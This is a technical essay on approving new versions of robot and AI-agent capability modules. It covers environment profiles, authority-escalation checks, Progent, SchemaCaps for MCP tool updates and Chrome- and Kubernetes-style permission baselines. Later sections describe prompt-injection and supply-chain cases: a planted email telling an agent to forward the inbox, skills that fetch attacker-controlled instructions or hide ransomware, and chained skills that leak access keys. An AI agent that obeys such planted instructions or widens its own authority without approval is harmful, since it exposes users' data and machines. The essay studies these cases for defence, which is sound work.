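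If so, the system refused more than half of the good versions under every profile, including simulation, where the rules are loosest and a bad version can do little damage. The initial screening had refused none of the good versions, so the refusals must come from later stages or different thresholds, and Qin and colleagues do not say which. A developer who works mainly in simulation would have reason to switch such a system off.

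On this reading, the system distinguished good candidates from bad ones: it accepted 41 of the 90 good versions in simulation, the loosest profile, and 32 under the human-shared profile, the strictest, and it accepted no faulty ones. The effect of the profile itself is less certain. The strictest profile produced nine more refusals out of 90 than the loosest, but the rates varied between seeds by a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points in simulation and 4.4 under the human-shared profile, and the paper reports no significance test.

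A larger problem is that the faulty candidates counted as faulty under all three profiles, so a checker could catch them all without considering the environment. To test whether a checker assigns versions to the right settings, researchers would need candidates that are acceptable in simulation but dangerous near people, with a separate correct answer for each profile. Qin and colleagues announced a measure of this kind, the consistency of verdicts across profiles, but do not report it.

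### When the setting changes

A verdict applies to a version under a particular profile, so a change of profile can invalidate it while the module is running. Suppose a person opens the gate and walks into the fenced cell while version 1.3 is at work. The system has to detect the person and stop the arm, then switch to the human-shared profile and check which active modules are admissible under it. Version 1.3 is not admissible, so grasping stays off until the system has confirmed that the cell is empty.

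*Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes a similar scenario. A mobile robot fetches an object from a shared workspace, where policy has already reduced its grip force and speed. When a person comes close, the runtime pauses the grasp and hands the decision to a human supervisor. The robot resumes once the person has moved away. Here, however, the human-shared profile was in force from the start.

In the same paper's experiments, the simulated monitor detected 69.1% of cases of excessive force but only 24.2% of cases in which a person came too close. The researchers explain that, to avoid false alarms, they designed it to respond to human proximity only under the human-shared profile. This suggests that the monitor could miss a person who enters the fenced cell. The person's arrival ought to change the profile, but the monitor ignores human proximity under the profile in force.

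The researchers call this a calibration problem and suggest making the monitor more sensitive when people are expected. That would help with a scheduled repair but not with someone who walks in unannounced. Any sensor whose signal can change the profile, such as a switch on the gate, needs to stay active under every profile.

The system also needs new verdicts quickly. In the simulation, the checks before an action took about one microsecond, and the researchers estimate that messages between components of a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. Testing a version takes far longer, so operators should test each version in advance for every profile the robot may enter and store the results with that version. If the new profile has no stored result, the module should stay off.

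New limits can be dangerous if they take effect during an action. An arm that is holding a heavy part with 28 N may drop it if the system enforces a limit of 20 N. The profile therefore needs a rule for actions in progress. For example, the arm could stop moving but keep its grip until a supervisor decides what to do.

A robot that regularly moves between settings raises a further difficulty, because the version registry that Qin and colleagues describe has exactly one active version of each module. If the best version for the cell is inadmissible near people, the robot must either use a weaker version everywhere or go without the module in the shared space. Keeping one active version per profile would solve this, but the registry would then have to switch versions whenever the profile changed. The system of Qin and colleagues can also restrict a version to lower-risk environments if its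 performance drops after activation, even when the robot has not changed settings. They call this profile demotion.

All of this depends on a correct label. If a technician starts a real arm with the simulator's configuration file, the checks apply rules that set no force limit and require no approvals, and the log shows nothing unusual. Monitoring also becomes less sensitive. In the experiments in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the monitor detected a violation with a probability equal to the profile's sensitivity setting, which was only 0.3 in simulation.

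A label that is too strict prevents some useful work but is less dangerous than one that is too loose. A system that cannot establish its profile should therefore assume the strictest one. The runtime in the paper follows a similar principle and halts all actions if the governance layer fails, although the researchers warn that this can cause failures in time-critical work. The agent should not be able to set the label, because it could then choose its own limits.

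### Conditions instead of labels

Automated driving describes a setting more precisely, using an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the idea to any AI-based system and to its learned components, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026).

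That paper also notes that most researchers represent an ODD as a region in a space with several dimensions. For a capability module, each dimension could be a measurable condition, such as the distance to the nearest person, the brightness of the light or the weight of the object. Let $D(\hat{c})$ be the region for which the candidate has approval and $x_t$ the conditions that the sensors measure at time $t$. The module may run only while

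$$x_t \in D(\hat{c}).$$

The robot can test this continuously, and a wrong label does much less harm because the measurements can reveal the error. The system can also react before it reaches the boundary. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews work in which a vehicle detects that it is approaching a limit and reduces its functions in time. If it cannot continue safely, it carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Research shows that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault. In the fenced cell, the arm could slow down when someone touches the gate and stop before they are within reach.

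Measured conditions alone cannot establish where a module may run, especially a learned one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. The limits they write for the whole system may differ from the range of data that the learned part can handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise distinguishes the ODD from the developers' model of it, which leaves some of the domain uncovered. A grasping module might therefore meet every condition for the fenced cell and still fail on a transparent part because its training data contained none.

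A second learned system could monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but it would also need assurance. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* excludes neural detectors for this reason, since each would need its own ODD.

### Approval after an update

An ODD describes where a system may operate, but operators also need to know whether an old approval still holds after the software changes. For road vehicles, this is covered by UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which entered into force on 22 January 2021 and concerns the approval of vehicles with regard to software updates and the systems manufacturers use to manage them. According to slides by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, the regulation aims to ensure that the software on a vehicle complies, and continues to comply, with the vehicle's type approval (an authority's approval of a vehicle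 model). Approval at the factory is not enough because manufacturers intend to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already on the road.

The glossary entry *UNECE R156*, from the software company itemis, says that manufacturers must always have proof of which software version is installed on each vehicle type and whether an update affects that type's approval. Manufacturers can use a number called the RXSWIN to identify the software relevant to approval under a particular regulation. A working-group document summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* would require an RXSWIN for every type approval that the manufacturer assesses when updating registered vehicles, except where it plans no software updates for the regulated system.

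Robot operators could keep similar records, with a separate approval for each combination of module version, robot and profile. When a new version arrives, they would first work out which approvals the change affects. Version 1.3 of the grasping module affects the approvals for the fenced cell, because it grips harder and retries more often. A version that only translated the module's error messages might affect none, though someone would still have to confirm that nothing else had changed.

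### The robot and its application

Standards for industrial robots suggest why a module's developer alone cannot settle whether it is fit to work near people. The main standard, ISO 10218, has a new 2025 edition, whose Part 1 covers the robot itself. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the new edition adds requirements for operating modes, divides robots into two classes and specifies a test of the maximum force that Class I robots can exert. It also includes safety requirements, previously in a separate technical specification (ISO/TS 15066), for robots intended for collaborative applications.

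Part 2 deals with the installation around the robot. According to The Robot Report, it covers the design and integration of robot applications and cells, with an emphasis on risk assessment. The new edition explicitly covers the parts, the intended use and the safeguards, which the previous edition treated as implied, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

The ISO working group advises against the word "cobot", short for collaborative robot, because only an application, not a robot, can be collaborative, as the chipmaker Analog Devices explains in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*. Any robot can work in a collaborative application if it has the right external equipment.

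If that is true of robots, it is also true of their modules. An environment tag for shared spaces can show at most that the developer tested the module in one such space, with a particular gripper, object and set of sensors. The same grasp may be harmless with a sponge but dangerous with a knife. Whoever assesses the risks of an installation has to decide whether the tag applies there. A new version of the module can change the answer even if the robot, the room and the people stay the same.

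## Authority escalation: does the new version hold more power than the approved one?

A policy usually covers many modules, so it leaves room that no single module has used. A new version can grow into that room without breaking any rule. The authority escalation check detects this growth by comparing the candidate $\hat{c}$ with the approved baseline $b$. The candidate passes when

$$\text{Auth}(\hat{c}) \subseteq \text{Auth}(b),$$

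where $\text{Auth}$ stands for a module's authority. Version 1.3 of the grasping module fails this check in the fenced cell, because its 28 N is within policy but exceeds the 20 N of version 1.2.

When a candidate fails the escalation check, the old approval no longer covers it, because the tests and risk assessment behind that approval concerned a gripper that could press with 20 N at most. The failure doesn't show that the candidate is dangerous. If operators lower the limit in the cell to 18 N, a candidate identical to version 1.2 passes the escalation check but fails the permission scope check, so neither check can replace the other.

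### A policy check without the old version

Qin and colleagues say that detecting policy drift during upgrades requires a comparison with the active version, but their formula for policy compatibility omits that version. Their pseudocode omits it too, since the policy procedure takes only the candidate, the policy and the governance context, while the procedures for interface, behaviour and recovery each take both versions.

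Each entry in the registry includes a permission profile and the identifier of a parent version, so a checker could compare a new version's permissions with its parent's. But the parent may be the wrong baseline. If it is only the version from which a learning process produced the new one, it may never have been approved.

The experiment with faulty candidates doesn't show whether the prototype compares a new version's permissions with the previous version's. Qin and colleagues defined permission expansion as a request for broader access than the previous version had, possibly beyond what policy covered. A checker that compared requests only against the policy might have caught all six such candidates. Distinguishing the two designs would require a candidate that requested new access within policy, and the researchers report no result for one.

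Their scoring also suits this check poorly. In the sample scores they publish, candidates with expanded permissions receive 0.83 out of 1 for policy compatibility, below the threshold of 0.90. When the researchers loosened all thresholds by 10%, the policy threshold fell to 0.81, which a score of 0.83 would pass. The overall detection rate for faulty candidates fell from 75% to 37.5%. A requested permission, such as direct control of the motors, is either in the approved set or not, so a test of set inclusion gives the same answer wherever the thresholds are.

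### Which approved version?

The obvious baseline for a candidate is the active version it will replace, but comparing only those two can miss a gradual increase in authority. Suppose the developer of the grasping module raises the force in small steps instead of going straight to 28 N. If operators compare each release only with the one before, and allow increases of up to 10% without review because measured forces vary a little, the force could reach 28 N without ever being reviewed.

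| Version | Maximum force | Increase over previous version | Increase over version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (reviewed) | 20.0 N | – | – |
| 1.2.1 | 22.0 N | 10% | 10% |
| 1.2.2 | 24.2 N | 10% | 21% |
| 1.2.3 | 26.6 N | 10% | 33% |
| 1.2.4 | 29.3 N | 10% | 46% |

Every release passes, but after four of them the arm can grip with $20 \times 1.1^4 \approx 29.3$ N. That is 46% more than anyone reviewed, yet still within the policy's 30 N limit. A fifth increase, to 32.2 N, would be the first to exceed the limit.

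The tolerance allows this. Strict inclusion is transitive, so if each version's authority lies within that of its predecessor, the last version's authority lies within that of the first. "At most 10% more" isn't transitive, and $n$ steps allow growth by a factor of $1.1^n$. If operators instead measure every release against version 1.2, the tolerance applies only once, and version 1.2.2 already needs a review. Reviewing every step is only a partial safeguard, because four reviewers who each see a 10% increase may each consider it minor. A request for approval should therefore also show the total growth since the last full assessment.

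Google's Chrome browser uses yet another baseline for its extensions, which are small programs that add functions to the browser. Under Chrome's *Permission warning guidelines*, an update that adds a permission with a warning disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. According to *Extension Permissions*, from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, the browser stores two sets of permissions for each extension. The active permissions are those the extension has now, and the granted permissions are all those the user has ever granted and not revoked. An update counts as an increase only if it requests a permission outside the granted set. If an extension has the permission "foo" in version 1, drops it in version 2 and requests it again in version 3, it keeps working for people who installed version 1, but the browser disables it for people who started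 with version 2 because they never granted "foo".

This baseline spares users from answering the same question twice, but an approval still applies after the version that prompted it has been replaced. Suppose a supervisor approved direct motor commands for version 1.4 of the grasping module, and the developer removed them in version 1.5. Under Chrome's rule, version 1.6 could restore them without a new approval, even if its code had little in common with version 1.4. For a module that moves physical objects, it seems safer to lower the baseline whenever a new version has less authority, even if that means repeating a few questions.

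Chrome also compares warning messages rather than permissions. Some permissions, such as data storage, have no message because Chrome's developers consider them relatively harmless, and an update can add them freely. Others fall under a broader permission, as when an extension that can already read the user's browsing history asks for the list of most visited sites. Optional permissions never disable an extension on update, because the browser asks the user when the extension first requests them. A robot could hardly use this rule, because the request might come while it is grasping an object.

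Whichever baseline operators choose, they need to store its authority as well as its version number. Chrome synchronises the approved version's number across a user's devices, but not the granted permissions. Chromium lists a fault this causes. A user installs version 1 on one device and later signs in on another, which downloads version 2. The browser on the second device disables version 2 even if it requests no new permissions, because it has no record of the permissions granted to version 1.

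The stored record also has to match the permissions in force. In Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of computers, a role is a named set of permissions. One command updates roles from a file, but according to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, it removes permissions missing from the file only if the administrator adds an option. Without that option, a record copied from the file could omit permissions the role still has, while one copied from the running system could include permissions nobody meant to keep.

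### Testing inclusion when the rules are complicated

Access policies with conditions and text patterns are harder to compare than short lists of permissions, because each may cover an unlimited number of requests. Zelkova, which Backes and colleagues described in 2018, compares such policies on Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to *CloudSec* (2023), it translates the policies into logical formulas and uses SMT solvers to verify whether one policy is less permissive than another or equally permissive. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

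*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the test in full. Let $[\![P]\!]$ be a formula that is true for exactly the requests that policy $P$ allows. The solver looks for a request that satisfies

$$[\![P_{\text{new}}]\!] \wedge \neg [\![P_{\text{old}}]\!].$$

A solver can search for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. If no such request exists, the new policy adds no authority. If the solver finds one, the reviewer gets a concrete example of the new authority, which is more useful than a bare failure. Repeating the search with the two policies swapped shows whether the new one refuses anything the old one allowed.

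Counting the requests a policy allows measures how permissive it is. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that some researchers use an SMT solver to bring this number below a threshold. But the count is a poor measure of escalation, because one new request that deletes a database matters more than a thousand that read the time.

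Solvers sometimes fail to finish. In a *CloudSec* example, the solver Z3 hung on a proof about policies with just one text field, though another solver, cvc5, completed it. *Cedar* (2024) addresses the problem by designing the policy language so that a solver can in principle always decide such questions correctly. With other languages, a checker needs a time limit and should treat an unfinished comparison as a possible escalation.

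*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to an agent while it works. A language model reads the user's task and writes a policy that lists which tool calls the agent may make and with which arguments. As the agent gathers information, the model proposes updates, and an SMT solver checks whether each one narrows or expands what the policy allows. Updates that narrow it take effect automatically, but those that expand it need approval first.

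In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the policy must expand to allow reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model follows this instruction and proposes to allow outgoing mail, the solver classifies the update as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

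Shi and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of calls open to the agent can't grow without approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, their success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of updates needed approval. The protection depends on the approver, and operators can set it to accept every expansion.

The definitions in their overview leave one case unclear. An update counts as an expansion if the new set of allowed calls contains all the old calls and at least one more, and otherwise as a narrowing. If an update removes one call and adds another, the new set neither contains the old one nor is a subset of it. Such an update must count as an expansion for monotonic confinement to hold. The escalation condition treats it as one, because a single added call means the new set is no longer a subset of the old one.

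### Compatible updates that widen authority

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies tools that change after the user has approved them, whereas in Progent the policy changes and the tools stay the same. The paper deals with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents use tools that other parties provide on servers. A server publishes each tool with a name, a description and a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. A new release of the server may come out a few days after a user approves the tool.

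Desktop Commander is a server that lets agents run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its tool `execute_command` accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, an arbitrary string that selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a user who had restricted the permitted commands with one interpreter in mind could no longer rely on the restriction, because the agent could now choose a different one.

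Let $[\![S]\!]$ be the set of calls that a schema $S$ accepts. The change from $S$ to $S'$ is backward compatible when

$$[\![S]\!] \subseteq [\![S']\!],$$

so that every call that used to work still does. Ameur and colleagues call the change non-amplifying when

$$\pi_K[\![S']\!] \subseteq \pi_K[\![S]\!].$$

Here $K$ is the set of arguments that carry authority, and $\pi_K$ keeps only their values. The inclusions run in opposite directions because compatibility protects programs that depend on the old calls, while non-amplification protects the person who approved them. A change can satisfy either condition without the other, or violate both. For example, a new required argument can break the old calls and also give the agent a new choice.

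An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, on whose behalf it acts, how it runs or where data goes. Examples are the `shell` argument and a web address to which the tool sends its results. Search filters, page numbers and free text don't carry authority. The client, the program that passes the agent's calls to the server, classifies arguments without relying on the server. It can keep a list of harmless arguments and treat all others as authority-bearing. The list is empty by default, so a malicious developer can't avoid the check by giving an argument an innocent name.

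A schema may also accept arguments it doesn't declare. A developer could exploit this by opening a closed schema to undeclared arguments in one release and declaring the desired argument in the next, when it would no longer be newly accepted. SchemaCaps prevents this by counting the opening itself as growth.

### Missing values and combinations

The comparison uses effective values, because a call can leave arguments out. The effective value of an argument is the value given in the call or, if the call gives none, the default in the schema. If there is no default, the effective value is $\bot$, which means the server sets the value.

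Suppose a deployment tool has an optional argument `env` whose only permitted value, and default, is `test`. The next version removes the argument. The new schema accepts fewer calls than the old one, so comparing the valid calls shows no growth. But the tool, which could deploy software only to the test system, now deploys it to whichever system the server selects, and the effective value of `env` has changed from `test` to $\bot$.

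Non-amplification also has to hold for combinations of arguments. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the approved version of a tool requires either `id` or `full_path` to identify its target, and the new version requires neither. Each argument could already be omitted, so neither has gained a new value, but now both can be omitted at once, which leaves the server to choose the target.

Checking the arguments one by one is enough when the old schema allowed every combination of the individual values, that is, when $\pi_K[\![S]\!]$ is the product of the sets $\pi_a[\![S]\!]$ for each argument $a$ in $K$. If no argument has gained a value, then

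$$\pi_K[\![S']\!] \subseteq \prod_{a \in K} \pi_a[\![S']\!] \subseteq \prod_{a \in K} \pi_a[\![S]\!] = \pi_K[\![S]\!].$$

The last step fails if the old schema made the values allowed for one argument depend on another. The same applies to a robot module whose manifest allows a grip of 28 N only at low speed. If the next version removes that condition, the maximum force and maximum speed stay the same, but the arm can now use both at once.

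### The rule for keeping an approval

When a server publishes a new version of an approved tool, the client goes through these steps:

1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend the tool.
2. If the client's own list now marks as harmless an argument that used to count as authority-bearing, suspend the tool.
3. If the tool has lost its read-only label, or has gained a label for destructive actions or for contact with outside systems, suspend it.
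4. If the schema is unchanged, keep the approval, even if the description is new.
5. If the old schema links its arguments, or the client can't resolve a reference in the schema, suspend the tool.
6. Examine every argument that isn't on the harmless list. Suspend the tool if an argument is new on a closed schema, has become optional, newly accepts `null`, has a different default, or has disappeared although it was required or had a default. Do the same if the schema has opened to undeclared arguments, or if the client can't show that an argument's new values lie within the old ones.
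7. Otherwise, transfer the approval to the new schema and sign a record of the decision.

The agent can't see or call a suspended tool. The user may approve the new version, restrict its arguments or refuse it. If a later release stays within the schema the user approved, the tool becomes available again without a prompt to the user. Each time approval carries over without a prompt, the new schema becomes the baseline, so unlike under Chrome's rule, the baseline shrinks when a new version narrows the schema.

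Step 6 depends on a program that compares schemas, and no program can do this correctly for every possible pair. Ameur and colleagues corrected how an existing checker handled true-or-false arguments and made it search randomly for a counterexample each time it reported an inclusion. On 314 pairs in which inclusion didn't hold, the original checker wrongly accepted 37 and the improved one accepted none.

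They also proved that silent transfers can't add up to growth. Let $S_0, \dots, S_n$ be successive schemas of a tool, with the client transferring the approval at each step, and let $\text{Auth}(S, P)$ be the calls that both the schema $S$ and the user's policy $P$ accept. Then

$$\pi_K \text{Auth}(S_n, P) \subseteq \pi_K \text{Auth}(S_0, P).$$

The proof uses transitivity to combine the inclusions from the individual steps, and the researchers verified it with Coq, a program for formal mathematical proofs. It assumes that the classification of the arguments stays fixed and that the checker was right at every step. Extending the result from calls to their effects also requires assuming that the server does no more than the arguments permit. This assumption fails if the server's behaviour changes while its schema stays the same.

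The result also holds only until the user first approves a wider schema. That schema starts a new chain, so a user who approves four successive increases of 10% ends up with 46% more than at the start.

The proof assumes the inclusion at each step, so it didn't reveal gaps in the rule. Ameur and colleagues generated 600 artificial changes, of which 330 amplified authority. The version of the rule that conference reviewers had seen silently accepted 27 of these, and 24 of those removed an argument, as in the `env` example. The corrected rule accepted none, either in this set or in a second one with 333 amplifying changes. It also required approval for 123 of the 270 harmless changes in the first set, often because the old schema linked its arguments.

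### What the rules cost in practice

To find out whether such updates occur in real software, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 published releases of 39 MCP servers, dating from January 2025 to September 2026, and retrieved each release's list of tools. Between consecutive releases, they found 1,197 changes to the input schema of an existing tool. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened the schema in some way.

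Many of the 412 are probably harmless, because with an empty list even a higher limit on search results counts as growth. To find the changes that mattered, the researchers used a program that flags arguments by name, and it flagged 84 compatible changes. Two researchers then labelled 176 arguments separately, and a third settled their 29 disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and added ten that the program had missed. At least 76 compatible changes, or 13%, therefore added or widened an argument that carries authority.

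That share can't be generalized to all MCP servers. The 84 flagged changes came from only six servers, and two of those accounted for 62. None came from the official reference servers. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the servers, the flagged share ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. They chose official and popular servers rather than a random sample, and excluded servers that agents reach over the web. They also did all the annotation themselves, and finalized their method for classifying changes after collecting the data.

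The same releases show how often each rule would have required a new approval for an existing tool.

| Rule | The approval survives if | New approvals | What can change silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | nothing in the definition has changed | 2,004 | nothing in the definition |
| Pin the input schema | the schema is identical | 1,197 | the description |
| Simple inclusion | every new call was valid before | 693 | effective values, as with `env` |
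| SchemaCaps, empty list | no argument has widened | 645 | the description, and schemas that narrow |
| Compatibility | every old call remains valid | 617 | all 412 compatible widenings |
| SchemaCaps, labels based on names | no argument with a suspicious name has widened | 413 | arguments with unsuspicious names |

SchemaCaps with an empty list required only 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule, but the two rules required approval for largely different changes. SchemaCaps accepted, without approval, 394 of the 617 changes for which the compatibility rule required it. These changes might have caused old calls to fail, but they gave the tool no new authority. SchemaCaps also required approval for the 412 widenings that the compatibility rule lets through.

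Under pinning, the simplest rule, an approval covers one exact definition and any change cancels it. Pinning catches every schema change without a theory of which arguments matter. If a developer changes a tool's behaviour and narrows its schema in the same release, pinning requires a new approval, while SchemaCaps detects only the narrowing. However, pinning the schema takes almost twice as many approvals as SchemaCaps, and pinning the whole definition adds 807 more for changes to a description or title alone.

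Nobody has measured how many of the 645 requests users would find unnecessary, or how carefully they would read them. More than half of schema changes required approval, compared with 6% of policy updates in Progent, probably because a policy written for one task tends to narrow as the task becomes clearer, whereas software tends to gain features. A comparison rule that works well within a single task may therefore produce far more requests when operators apply it to new versions.

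Ameur and colleagues also tested the rules against staged attacks. In one, an update let a reporting tool send to new destinations, and a message in the inbox instructed the agent to forward reports to an outside address. The compatibility rule let the report through, while pinning and SchemaCaps both stopped it. SchemaCaps with name-based labels missed a different attack that widened `env`, because that name matched none of its patterns. The researchers replaced the agent with a script that always obeyed the planted instruction, so the tests show what the client would block, but not how often a real model would attempt such a call.

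Existing clients don't appear to check whether a new version holds more power than the approved one. On 30 September 2026 the researchers surveyed eight products, running four of them, reading the source code of one and relying on documentation for the other three. Their test server changed a file-reading tool mid-session. It removed a sandbox restriction and added an argument for an outside web address, but kept the tool's name and description. None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine required a new approval for a widened schema. VS Code, for example, identifies a tool by its name, so the earlier approval still applies. The Vercel AI SDK can report that a definition has changed if a developer switches the feature on, but it doesn't distinguish a wider schema from a narrower one. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor describes no such check, and the researchers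 could not observe what the programs do.

### Who may grant the difference

When a candidate exceeds its baseline, someone has to decide whether to grant the additional authority. Kubernetes restricts who can grant it through roles. A user may create or change a role only if they already hold every permission in it, at the same scope, or if an administrator has given them a special right called `escalate`. For instance, a user who can't list the secrets in a cluster can't create a role that allows it unless they have `escalate`. A similar rule applies to assigning a role to someone, where the special right is called `bind`.

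Kubernetes thus compares the new role with the person who edits it, not with the old role:

$$\text{Auth}(\text{new role}) \subseteq \text{Auth}(\text{editor}).$$

This rule prevents people from gaining rights they lack by writing them into a role. It doesn't detect escalation between versions. An administrator with full rights can widen a role as far as they like without a warning, and a user with few rights may be unable to restore a small permission that the role had a week earlier.

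Capability modules need that protection too, particularly when a language model writes the new versions. If the process that produces candidates could also approve them, it could give a module direct control of the motors even if it lacked that control itself. A deployment gate can prevent this by comparing the new version's authority with the baseline to determine whether it needs a new approval, and with the approver's own authority to determine who may give it.

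## How a version gains authority without declaring it

The policy check designed by Qin and colleagues compares what a candidate declares with the baseline, so it cannot detect undeclared growth in authority. They cite research on version numbers in which about a third of library releases broke existing programs despite their labels, and conclude that a checker should validate compatibility automatically instead of trusting what a release declares. They apply this principle in their behaviour tests but not in their permission check.

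A version can therefore gain authority in at least five ways that leave the manifest as it was.

| Route | What stays the same | What grows | Why the three checks miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | manifest | what the module does with its rights | they repeat their earlier verdicts |
| Approval by name | name and approval | whatever the new content can do | nothing triggers them |
| Content fetched at run time | every file in the package | what the fetched code or text can do | there is no new version to check |
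| Writes to shared files | the right to write | what later sessions and other modules do | the write is within policy and the baseline |
| Combination | each module's permissions | what the modules can do together | they examine one module at a time |

### New behaviour behind the same manifest

Agent skills show how far a declaration can fall short of what a module can do. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, analyse the open standard for these packages, which several dozen agent products have adopted. A user approves a skill on the strength of its description and whatever else they read at the time. After that, the skill can direct the agent to do anything the agent is able to do. If $D$ is the set of actions the skill declares and $X$ the set of actions open to the agent, the approval in effect covers

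$$X = D \cup (X \setminus D),$$

although the user considered only $D$. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the consent gap. An update can draw on any part of $X \setminus D$ without changing its description.

The standard lets an author list the tools a skill may use, but it doesn't require a runtime to enforce the list. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code applies the list when deciding on tool calls, but the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, doesn't. A skill that someone reviews under Claude Code and deploys under the SDK can gain authority without any change to its files.

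The agent may be unable to notice what a module does. When a skill runs a script, the agent receives the output but never sees the code. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025, security researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this with a skill presented as an image converter. Its script ran ransomware and returned normal output to the agent. The demonstration involved a single version, but an update to a harmless converter could do the same without changing its description.

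For a check on declarations to be sound, what a module does must stay within what its calls request. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state this as

$$\text{Eff}(S, a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a),$$

where $\text{Req}(a)$ is the set of protected effects that action $a$ requests and $\text{Eff}(S, a)$ the set it produces when the system is in state $S$. A new implementation of a test tool might send the results to a remote service, where the old one kept them on the machine. If the call still requests only a local test, the inclusion fails, and the permission scope and escalation checks give the same verdicts as before. The environment-profile check has a slightly better chance because some of its limits apply to measured properties, such as the rate of anomalies. It helps only if the new behaviour shows up in a test and affects something the profile limits.

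### Approval that follows the name

Checks on a new version are useful only if its arrival triggers them. Under the skills standard, approval is tied to a skill's identity, not to its specific content, so a modified skill inherits the approval of the original. Li and colleagues add that no mechanism notifies users when an installed skill's content changes. The MCP clients described earlier that recognise a tool by its name have the same weakness.

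An established user base is valuable to an attacker because a malicious payload can reach it as a routine update, without anyone having to be persuaded to install something new. The security company Snyk documented skills that were harmless at first but built to receive a malicious payload once enough people had installed them. An attacker can also take over an honest developer's account. In both cases, an approval that covered only the approved content would lapse when that content changed.

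### Content that arrives after the review

Even an approval tied to every file in a package does not cover content that the package fetches when it runs. A script may depend on an outside library without fixing the version, so the runtime installs whichever version is current. SafeDep, a company that works on software supply chains, demonstrated this with a skill in January 2026. Li and colleagues point out that the malicious code need not exist at the time of review, so a more careful reviewer would not find it either. Developers can close this route with little effort by fixing the versions.

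Instructions can also arrive after a skill has been reviewed. According to Li and colleagues, researchers at Air Security tried this in June 2026. They submitted a skill to an open-source repository, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it, and then advertised it to designers and marketers. The skill told the agent to consult a documentation page that the researchers controlled. Once the skill had gained users, the researchers changed the page and, by their own account, gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The change turned a module that read documentation into one that carried out an outsider's instructions with the agent's own access. Every scanner that examined the skill had reported it as clean, and the researchers disclosed the operation themselves.

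The same group scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, rely on instructions from outside pages that are not guaranteed to stay the same. Most of these pages are presumably harmless, and many skills have good reason to consult current documentation. But whoever controls such a page can change the skill's behaviour without releasing a new version. Similarly, if a robot's grasping module downloads its network weights at start-up, its grip could change while its manifest and code remain at version 1.3.

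### Writes that outlast the module

A module can also pass on authority by changing something that others read. Many agents load standing instructions at the start of each session from files such as `AGENTS.md`. A skill with permission to write in the workspace can add a line there, and the agent cannot tell that line from one the user wrote. The agent will follow the line in later sessions, even if the user has removed the skill or it is never active again.

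A new version can gain authority through a permission that its earlier version already had and that policy allows, such as the right to write files. The added authority takes effect in sessions and modules that the check never examined. Suppose the grasping module is allowed to write calibration data to a file that the motion planner also reads. If version 1.4 begins to write a higher speed limit into that file, its own permissions are unchanged, but the arm moves faster for every module that uses the planner.

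Settings files are even more sensitive because they can control what the agent is allowed to do. In February 2026, Check Point Research disclosed two flaws in Claude Code. Settings stored in a repository could make the program run commands at start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the repository. Another setting could send the program's traffic, including the user's authentication tokens, to an outside server. Anyone who could edit a project's settings therefore gained authority over the machines and accounts of people who opened it. Later releases fixed both flaws. Li and colleagues, who include them among their documented incidents, class them as implementation defects that one vendor can repair, unlike the consent gap, which comes from the standard.

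### Two permitted actions and an effect nobody approved

A module's authority can also grow through the other modules an agent uses with it. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backup skill that copies a user's access keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author that uploads recent files from that folder to a public service. Each skill has a legitimate purpose, but an agent that runs the first and then the second publishes the keys. An attacker can cause this by planting an instruction on a web page, without changing either skill.

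To detect such growth in an upgrade, the escalation check would have to compare whole sets of modules. Let $M$ be the other modules installed, and let $\text{Auth}$ of a set stand for everything its members can bring about together. The condition becomes

$$\text{Auth}(M \cup \{\hat{c}\}) \subseteq \text{Auth}(M \cup \{b\}).$$

A candidate may satisfy the old condition and fail this one. Suppose the grasping module has always written text diagnostics to a shared folder, and a maintenance module uploads that folder to the manufacturer. If the next version of the grasping module also saves camera images there, the robot will start sending the manufacturer images of the people around it. The condition also depends on $M$, so installing the maintenance module later would have the same result, with no new version of the grasping module to check.

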